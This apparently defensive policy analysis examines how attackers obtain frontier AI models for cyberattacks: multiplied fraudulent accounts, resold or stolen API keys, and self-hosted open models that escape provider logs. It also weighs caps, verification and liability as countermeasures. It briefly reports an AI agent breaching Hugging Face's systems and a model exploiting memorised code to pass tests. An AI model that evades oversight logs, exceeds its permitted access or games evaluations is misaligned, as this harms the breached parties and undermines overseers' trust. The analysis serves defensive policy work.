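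But the cap might also have made the campaign harder to notice. Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. If a cap halves an attacker's daily use but the company takes twice as long to notice, the attacker gets as many tokens as before, and spies can often wait that long.

Some criminals finish before a daily or weekly cap would have much effect. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, attackers went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. By the estimate above, a cap of 5 million tokens would have stopped each account after about 40 requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests the attackers needed, so it is unclear whether the cap would have stopped them in time.

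Caps should work better when the harm grows with the amount of use. The same report describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude, posing as real people, handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. With a cap of 1,000 messages a day per account, the operators would have needed about 170 accounts, but they already had many throwaway accounts.

### Thousands of small accounts

The best evidence on how attackers might multiply their accounts comes from companies accused of copying Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic forbids others to do this with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts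 at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

Anthropic reported larger campaigns in September. The averages show how little each account had to do:

| Activity | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 700 in total |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 that day |
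| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 a day |

Alibaba's accounts averaged one exchange every 100 seconds, a rate an ordinary coding agent can easily exceed. Moonshot, which was secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude, averaged six requests a day per account, too few for any workable cap to stop. Some accounts may have been much busier than these averages, and the resellers' accounts may also have served other people. Even so, a cap on each account would have done little to stop this copying.

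If accounts are cheap, a cap only adds to the price of tokens. An account that lasts three days with a cap of 5 million tokens a day provides 15 million tokens. Musser's average estimate for the cost of a new account was $6.84, so the cap adds about 46 cents per million tokens. An attacker who wants 100 million tokens needs seven accounts, which add about $48 to the roughly $85 cost of the tokens, too little to deter someone with $100,000 at stake.

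A cap therefore limits rich and poor alike only if the rich can't buy more accounts. If an identity check raised the cost of each false account to a hypothetical $1,000, the seven accounts would cost $7,000. Anthropic can require customers it finds suspicious to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It also tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation so it can act against them together. If it recognised the 20 accounts in the first example as one customer and gave them a single allowance, the attacker's 300 million tokens would fall to 15 million.

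### Why the same cap hurts defenders

Defenders who search for flaws may need more tokens than attackers, because an attacker can stop at the first useful flaw while a defender has to keep looking. Suppose a program has 200 parts and searching each one takes 5 million tokens. With a cap of 5 million tokens a day, a defender who follows the rules and uses one account needs 200 days to search the whole program. An attacker with 20 accounts who is banned after three days will have searched 60 parts, while the defender will have searched three.

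A cap that low would also hamper ordinary work. The developers in the TraceLab recordings used about 13 million tokens in an average session, mostly cached input, so many of them would have had to stop partway through. Even the much looser caps that companies have now could be too low for some users. The nine British government organisations that searched their own code each spent roughly $2,000 on tokens in a month, twice Anthropic's second-lowest spending cap. VentureBeat similarly warned that businesses with long-running projects might reach the 2025 weekly limits much faster.

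Once a defender has reached a cap on tokens, a discount doesn't let them use any more, so a company that gives away credits may also need to raise the recipients' caps.

### Caps that rise with verification

A company can instead keep the cap low for unverified customers and raise it for those it has verified. Suppose unverified accounts get 5 million tokens a day and verified defenders get 500 million. A defender can then search all 200 parts of the program in two days, while an attacker with 20 unverified accounts still gets only 300 million tokens in three days.

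An attacker could pass the check or take over a verified account. That account could use 1.5 billion tokens in three days, five times as many as the 20 unverified accounts together. The company would have to notice within about five hours to limit the attacker to a single attempt on the cyber range. Higher caps therefore require closer monitoring. Anthropic requires most members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some customers are exempt.

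In published schemes, a record of ordinary use or spending does more to raise a cap than proof of being a defender:

| Scheme | What customers need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard tiers | Usage history and good standing | Monthly caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 |
| Anthropic's custom tier | An agreement with its account team | No monthly spending cap |
| OpenAI's usage tiers | Enough total purchases | Generally higher limits across models |
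| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Proof of identity and security work | Fewer blocked requests and access to Mythos |

The verification programme mainly changes what defenders may ask and does not change subscribers' usage limits. An approved researcher on the Max plan can spend at most half of the weekly allowance on Mythos 5.1 and Fable combined before paying extra. On the cheaper Pro plan, any use of Mythos 5.1 costs extra. OpenAI's old GPT-3 quotas were closer to a verified cap, because developers had to explain their purpose before they could get more tokens.

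A provider can also let defenders work at volume by limiting what they receive. Anthropic lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, but they see only the findings and suggested patches and can't give the model other instructions. It bills the scans as ordinary use. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, so it could presumably allow more scanning than direct use. The findings could still help an attacker who scanned someone else's code, so the company would need to check who owns the code.

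## What happens when attackers use stolen or resold access?

An attacker who steals access to a closed model pays nothing for tokens, and one who buys it from a middleman may pay a tenth of the list price. Somebody else often pays the rest, usually the company that owns the stolen account. A higher list price may therefore hurt honest customers more than these attackers, and it can also encourage theft. A spending limit can still hold attackers back, because it applies to whoever is using the account.

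### What does resold access cost?

A middleman sends a customer's request to the AI company through an account the middleman controls, then passes back the answer. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a chain of specialists behind this service. Some supply accounts, others supply foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and hardly anyone runs the whole chain. If the AI company closes an account, the middleman can replace it within hours.

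In spring 2026 Qian found Chinese resellers charging 70–90% less than the official price. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports discounts in the same range from a study by the security company Okta. A marketplace that Cohen and Fogel investigated the previous winter for *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) offered only 40–60% off. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists a reseller with a median discount of 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

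Resellers also get some of this supply without theft, by collecting free trial credits through fake accounts, splitting one subscription among several customers, and exploiting discounts meant for companies or universities. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen or fraudulent payment cards.

Buyers of resold access don't always get the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 24 models sold by three resellers with those of known models. Eleven appeared to be a different model from the one advertised, though four of the substitutes were newer or larger. A Google model that passed this test still scored only about 37% on medical exam questions through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google. Four of the 17 resellers they identified had already closed.

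Long runs can also lose the cache discount. A reseller that keeps switching accounts may force the customer to pay the full input price for the same text again and again. The table shows what this could do to a run of 100 million tokens, which cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus at a list price of $5 per million input tokens:

| Access | Cache works | Cache never works |
|---|---|---|
| Official price | $85 | At least $500 |
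| 50% off | $43 | At least $250 |
| 80% off | $17 | At least $100 |
| 97.8% off | $2 | At least $11 |

An attacker with an 80% discount and no cache would pay more than an honest customer whose cache works.

An attacker who buys resold access may gain more from hiding from the AI company than from the discount. In the earlier example of an attacker's full price, tokens cost $0.85 per million and the risk of identification added $5. Suppose a middleman charges 80% less for tokens and cuts that risk by 90%. The full price falls from $5.85 to $0.67, which raises the attacker's chance of success in the spending model by about 16 percentage points. The discount alone would add one point, and the lower risk alone would add 11.

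However, the middleman can read everything the customer sends. Qian reports warnings from Chinese developers that resellers could use this data for fraud or blackmail. An attacker who buys access from a criminal has to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the attack, or to keep any copy from the police.

### What have victims lost?

The security company Sysdig described this kind of theft in May 2024 and named it "LLMjacking". Sysdig's *LLMjacking* estimated that a thief could run up more than $46,000 of charges a day if nobody intervened. That September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day.

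By 2026 real bills had reached that level. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on break-ins that its Mandiant division helped investigate, reports that charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million at some organisations (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim received a bill of almost $1 million.

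Covering that bill would take more than 16,000 monthly payments of $60, so the seller could hardly have offered that price if it had paid for its own tokens. An attacker on a plan like this pays nothing extra to use another million tokens.

Palo Alto Networks also reports a case in which thieves connected stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges. The company sells protection against such theft, as do Google, Sysdig and Pillar Security (where Cohen and Fogel work), so all four have a reason to stress the worst cases. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and sells no such protection, reports losing about $600,000 worth of tokens in March when someone used one of its keys for three weeks.

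Attempted thefts are much harder to interpret. Pillar set up decoy systems that looked like unprotected AI services and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. That figure counts attempts, not how many would have succeeded on a real system. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed to be looking for ways into company networks rather than model access to resell.

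In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, alleging that they had used stolen customer keys to get into its AI service and create harmful content (CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*). In an amended complaint, Microsoft also described what appeared to be stolen Google keys. These are one party's allegations, but they support the security companies' account of an organised trade. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into people who created the tools, supplied them or used them.

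### Who buys it?

The defendants in Microsoft's case were making sexual images, including of celebrities, not breaking into computers. Many other buyers want a model for ordinary work. Qian's examples include students, professors, hobbyists and technology workers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers whose code used unofficial resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes roughly six sellers in one Beijing office building who advertise openly and take payment in yuan.

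Criminals use some stolen access to carry out attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. Google's investigators also found thieves who sold hijacked access and used it for their own operations.

The size of the resale market is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Okta observed nearly 900 active users of one resale service. If 1% of them were attackers, there would be about nine, and closing the service would mostly inconvenience programmers. But nine attackers could still do a lot of damage, because a successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range can cost as little as $50.

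### Can a higher list price encourage theft?

A stolen key is worth more when the tokens it buys are expensive:

resale value = share of list price that buyers pay × list price × tokens used before the key stops working

Suppose a stolen key lasts for 1 billion tokens at an official blended price of $0.85 per million, and buyers pay 20% of that price. The thief can earn $170, or $340 if the official price doubles and the discount stays the same. At the higher price, someone who has to spend $250 finding and testing a key would make a profit.

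If the official price doubled and the resale discount stayed the same, attackers who buy from a reseller would pay double too. But more stolen keys could push resale prices down, and a reseller's flat monthly fee might not change. Defenders who pay the official price would pay the full increase.

A spending limit in dollars removes the thief's extra gain. With a $500 limit, the key in this example is worth at most $100 to the thief, whatever the official price, because doubling the price halves the number of tokens the thief can use before reaching the limit.

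### Are defenders' accounts better targets?

Discounts and credits can make an account's owner less likely to notice a theft, without making the account less valuable to a thief. METR's stolen tokens came from credits that an AI developer had given it. Because METR wasn't paying, its budget didn't limit spending, and at the time it couldn't set a limit on that kind of key. Its researchers were also used to large bursts of activity and error messages. A security team that searches millions of lines of code every weekend might miss a theft for the same reason.

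A discount can also weaken a spending limit. If a utility pays 10% of the list price and its limit is a $500 bill, a thief can use $5,000 worth of tokens before reaching it. To prevent this, the AI company should count usage towards the limit at list price, even when the customer pays less.

Recipients may be tempted to sell their credits, since the trade in resold access already includes unused allowances. A volunteer with $2,000 of credit and no time to check any findings could sell the credit at 80% off for $400. Credits that expire quickly, or that pay only for scans of the volunteer's own project, would be harder to sell.

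Thieves may also want verified accounts because they give access to models or requests that the public can't buy. An attacker might pay far more than list price for that. In May 2026 someone warned METR, which has access to unreleased models, that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been after that access. They made heavy use of AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, and they tried to trick its staff. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

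### What is known about unauthorised use of Mythos?

A small group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and the group guessed the model's location partly from information leaked earlier. Two weeks after the release, the group was reportedly still using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks.

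Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The reports don't show that the group sold access or that anyone used it to attack a target. They suggest that neither the high price nor the choice of partners kept outsiders away for a full day.

Like IAPS, Surnow worries in *Who Pays?* that attackers will get a restricted model while most defenders are still shut out. Both suggest searching smaller customers' networks on their behalf instead of giving them the model. That would also leave fewer powerful accounts to steal.

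### Which limits still work after a theft?

Palo Alto Networks says many providers set no limit on how many tokens an account can use and bill for the total afterwards. Providers could instead turn spending limits on by default. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that in February 2026 a thief ran up that bill in two days on the account of a three-person firm in Mexico, which normally spent $180 a month. A default limit of five times the firm's usual spending would have stopped the thief at $900. A reseller would need about 1,100 accounts capped at $900 to supply $1 million worth of use, while one account without a limit could be enough.

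The limit has to cover the whole organisation. In one case Sugue describes, a thief kept creating and deleting temporary accounts while watching the victim's bill rise. Several victims had never turned on the AI services that the thieves used, so their default limit should have been zero. Thieves who steal an administrator's login can remove billing limits and switch off alerts, so raising a limit should need a second person's approval. That person must be easy to reach when the security team is dealing with an attack.

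A $900 limit would still allow 18 runs at $50 each, so it can't stop every break-in. But it makes cheap access scarcer, which should raise resellers' prices.

Short-lived credentials further reduce the value of a stolen key. The thief in METR's case used about $29,000 worth of tokens a day on average. At that rate, a key that expired after an hour would have given the thief about $1,200 worth. But the thief still had access to the computer that held the key, and could perhaps have taken a new key every hour.

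A second login check doesn't always help either. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of login tokens that still worked. A thief with one of these tokens can continue the real user's session without entering a password or passing the second check.

Tying access to registered computers or networks makes stolen credentials much harder to resell. The AI company, or a gateway run by the customer, rejects requests from anywhere else, so a key copied to a reseller's server is useless there. A thief who has broken into a registered machine could still send requests through it. But a reseller with hundreds of customers would have to send all their traffic through that one machine, which gives its owner a better chance of noticing.

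These measures protect real customers' accounts but do little about accounts that resellers open themselves. Identity checks may be cheaper to bypass than they seem. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, and mentions an earlier black market in which verified iris scans sold for under $30.

Some attackers may not need an AI company's account. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked spying group of running AI models on the cloud systems of organisations it had broken into. A victim organisation's own limit on cloud spending might catch this, but the AI developer's prices and caps wouldn't.

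### Who should bear the loss?

At present, the customer often pays for the stolen usage. Palo Alto Networks says victims have very little chance of recovering the money, and Google had reportedly not offered to reduce the Mexican firm's bill.

Charging customers for stolen use gives them a strong reason to protect their keys but gives AI companies only a weak reason to limit the damage. Suppose a provider's profit margin is 72%, the figure Patel estimated for Anthropic. Serving $82,000 worth of stolen use then costs the provider about $23,000. If the victim pays in full, the provider makes about $59,000 from the theft. If the provider cancels the bill, it loses the $23,000 and has a good reason to set a lower default limit.

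The limit could save far more than either side would spend on it. If 10 out of 10,000 small customers suffer a theft each year, at $82,000 per theft, the bills total $820,000 a year, or $82 per customer. A $900 limit would reduce that total to $9,000, or 90 cents per customer.

Full refunds would give customers less reason to guard their keys, and a dishonest customer could sell access and then report a theft. A fairer rule might make the customer pay up to the limit and the provider pay for anything beyond it. A customer who removed the limit would take on the whole risk.

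When stolen tokens were donated, the company that donated them already bears the loss. If the developer that supplied METR's credits had the same 72% margin, the theft cost it about $170,000. Companies that subsidise defenders therefore have a good reason to put a limit on every key they give out.

None of these rules compensates a hospital if someone uses the stolen tokens to break into it. According to Surnow, courts usually hold the breached organisation liable to its customers, but whether software makers and AI companies are also liable is unsettled. Surnow expects an AI company's liability to depend on how the government regulates access to its models. Liability for US gun makers works similarly, in that they are generally immune from claims over gun deaths but can lose that protection if they knowingly break the rules on sales.

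Making AI companies liable for all harm done through stolen or resold access would encourage them to watch for stolen accounts. It might also lead them to turn away small utilities and volunteers, whose accounts are harder to secure and bring in little money. Companies would have less reason to turn these users away if they were liable only when they failed to provide basic protections, such as default limits and short-lived keys.

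Resellers are the most obvious people to hold responsible, but they are hard to trace. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals whose identity customers couldn't verify.

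## What happens when a cheaper open model is nearly as good?

A company can't make attackers pay much more for its closed model than the best alternative would cost them. In most tests in 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in computer security, and they are much cheaper. Higher prices and tighter caps on a closed model can therefore delay some attackers, but only until an open model is good enough for the same job.

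### The most an attacker will pay

An attacker who can choose between a closed model and an open one will pay for the closed one up to this limit:

highest price = cost of the open model + (value of success × extra chance of success) − extra risk

The extra chance is how much more likely the closed model is to succeed than the open one. The extra risk is the amount the attacker would pay to avoid being identified from the AI company's records.

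Suppose a run costs $85 with the closed model and has a 30% chance of success, while a run with the open model costs $46 and has a 25% chance. If success is worth $1,000 to the attacker and they ignore the risk of being identified, they will pay up to $46 + $1,000 × 0.05 = $96 for a run with the closed model. The company can therefore add only $11 to its price before the attacker switches to the open model. Further increases have no effect on the attacker, who still has a 25% chance of success and an expected gain of $204, compared with $215 at the closed model's original price.

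An attacker with $10,000 at stake would pay up to $546, because the extra five percentage points are worth more to them. The closed-model company can charge such attackers a lot more, but it can't lower their chance of success by more than five percentage points.

### How AISI measured the lag

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models. For each one, it found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

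The first test used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On the simulated company network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. These two results give AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lag. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

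AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such ranges. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest.

This method also measures only how long past open models took to catch up with old closed ones. Defenders need to know how long the next one will take, which may differ, as *How far behind are open models?* points out. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

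### Cheaper runs that stop earlier

AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices. The last column counts only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Pair | Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| 1 | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

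DeepSeek's run cost about a seventieth as much as the Opus run, but it didn't get as far. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models of its time. None of these four models completed the range, so nobody can work out the cost of a finished attack from their prices.

The cost per solved task is a fairer comparison because both models did the same work. But it leaves out every task that only the closed model could solve, which are the tasks an attacker would pay more for. For easier work, such as routine scripts, a higher price for Opus would only send attackers to a model that already costs less than a fortieth as much.

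### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

When AISI ran its comparison, the best closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testers at CAISI, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

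Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a little in July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American test in which it completed "The Last Ones" once. But UK AISI / CAISI report that it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. According to Crosley, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work and put it about four months behind the best US models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared it directly with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai released the weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

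Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, GLM-5.3. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3 came out, the best closed models were at about the level of Opus 4.6, so on this measure GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview. The size of April's jump may explain part of the disagreement. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes Barry's index, estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so an open model that falls just short of it is matched with a much older closed model.

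Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

When Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs for GLM-5.3 to find, the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. That memory would not help it find flaws in a company's private software. Closed models also do this, so scores on such tests are less reliable for both open and closed models.

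The most recent official test is consistent with CAISI's. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

### Attackers who leave no record

Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks it matters at least as much that no AI company has a record of what they do. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that attackers who used closed models had to accept "the cost of hiding in a panopticon", because the company kept a log that could later expose their methods and targets, even if they opened false accounts and tricked the model into helping. GLM-5.2 was the first open model that many people considered good enough for long jobs, and attackers can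 run it in private.

The invented figures used earlier put the risk of identification at $5 per million tokens, which adds $500 to the cost of a run of 100 million tokens. The attacker with $1,000 at stake would then lose money on such a run with the closed model, even if the tokens were free. With the open model and no company records, the same attacker can expect to gain $204.

But running the model privately costs more. Saxe says GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which are data-centre chips. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, they would cost $384 a day, far more than the $46 that Z.ai would charge for a run. If a run takes a day, the attack in the example is profitable only if the attacker shares the chips between at least two runs. An attacker could pay a hosting company instead, but that company may keep records too. Saxe expects criminals to get around this by selling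 each other private access, as they already sell stolen passwords.

It's also unclear how many attackers the records had deterred. The spies and criminals whom Anthropic caught in 2025 and 2026 used Claude despite the logs, and stolen accounts can hide a user's identity. There is also little public evidence that attacks have surged since open models improved. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is somewhat reassuring, but when attackers run a model privately, there is no company log that investigators could use to link it to an attack.

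If Saxe is right, raising the price of a closed model will push some attackers to a model that nobody monitors. The company might have caught them if they had stayed.

### How much is a few months worth?

Suppose a closed model uncovers a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, and attackers can find it only when an open model catches up. The table shows how many organisations would still be exposed, with invented repair speeds:

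| Time for half of the remaining organisations to install the fix | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Under 1% | Almost none |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 1 year | 79% | 67% |

Organisations that repair quickly hardly need the extra three months. The slowest organisations benefit somewhat, but most of them would still be exposed when the three months end.

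Defenders who get access late also have less time before an open model catches up. GPT-6 Astra, which can complete AISI's hardest cyber range, came out on 3 September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one will match it between early January and early April 2027. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion of support by early March. A water utility that receives its credits in mid-December would have between three weeks and three and a half months before an equally capable open model arrives.

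The lag in cyber ability could easily change. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, so the cyber lag could still shrink. It could also grow if closed models make another jump like April's, or if fewer companies release their best models' weights.

Usage caps stop restraining attackers at the same time as prices do. An attacker who runs an open model can generate as many tokens as their computers can produce, and no company can cut off their access to the model.

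### Open models for defenders left out

Open models also help defenders whom the restricted programmes exclude. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

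The best example so far comes from Hugging Face, whose systems one of OpenAI's agents breached in July. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after the safeguards on US models blocked the work. A discount on those models would not have helped.

Defenders can also run an open model on their own machines, so they don't have to send private code or records of an attack to an AI company. Nobody can withdraw the model either, which matters most outside the United States. When the US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, a hospital that relied on either of them would have had to stop using it. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, accepts that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, although Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

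Cheap open models also make discounts on closed ones less valuable. Even at 90% off, Opus 4.5 would cost $1.25 per task on the tasks that it and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved reliably, more than four times DeepSeek's price. A defender who does mostly routine checks could manage without the discount. Credits are more useful for the difficult searches that open models can't yet complete.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model's most sensitive abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the most capable models for security work.

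Two weeks is very little time for repairs. In the earlier example, finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix took 100 days, so Z.ai would release the weights when the software maker had barely started writing the fix. A 100-day delay would cover the whole process, but a competitor could release a similar model in that time. Z.ai would then have given up its lead without protecting anyone for the full period.
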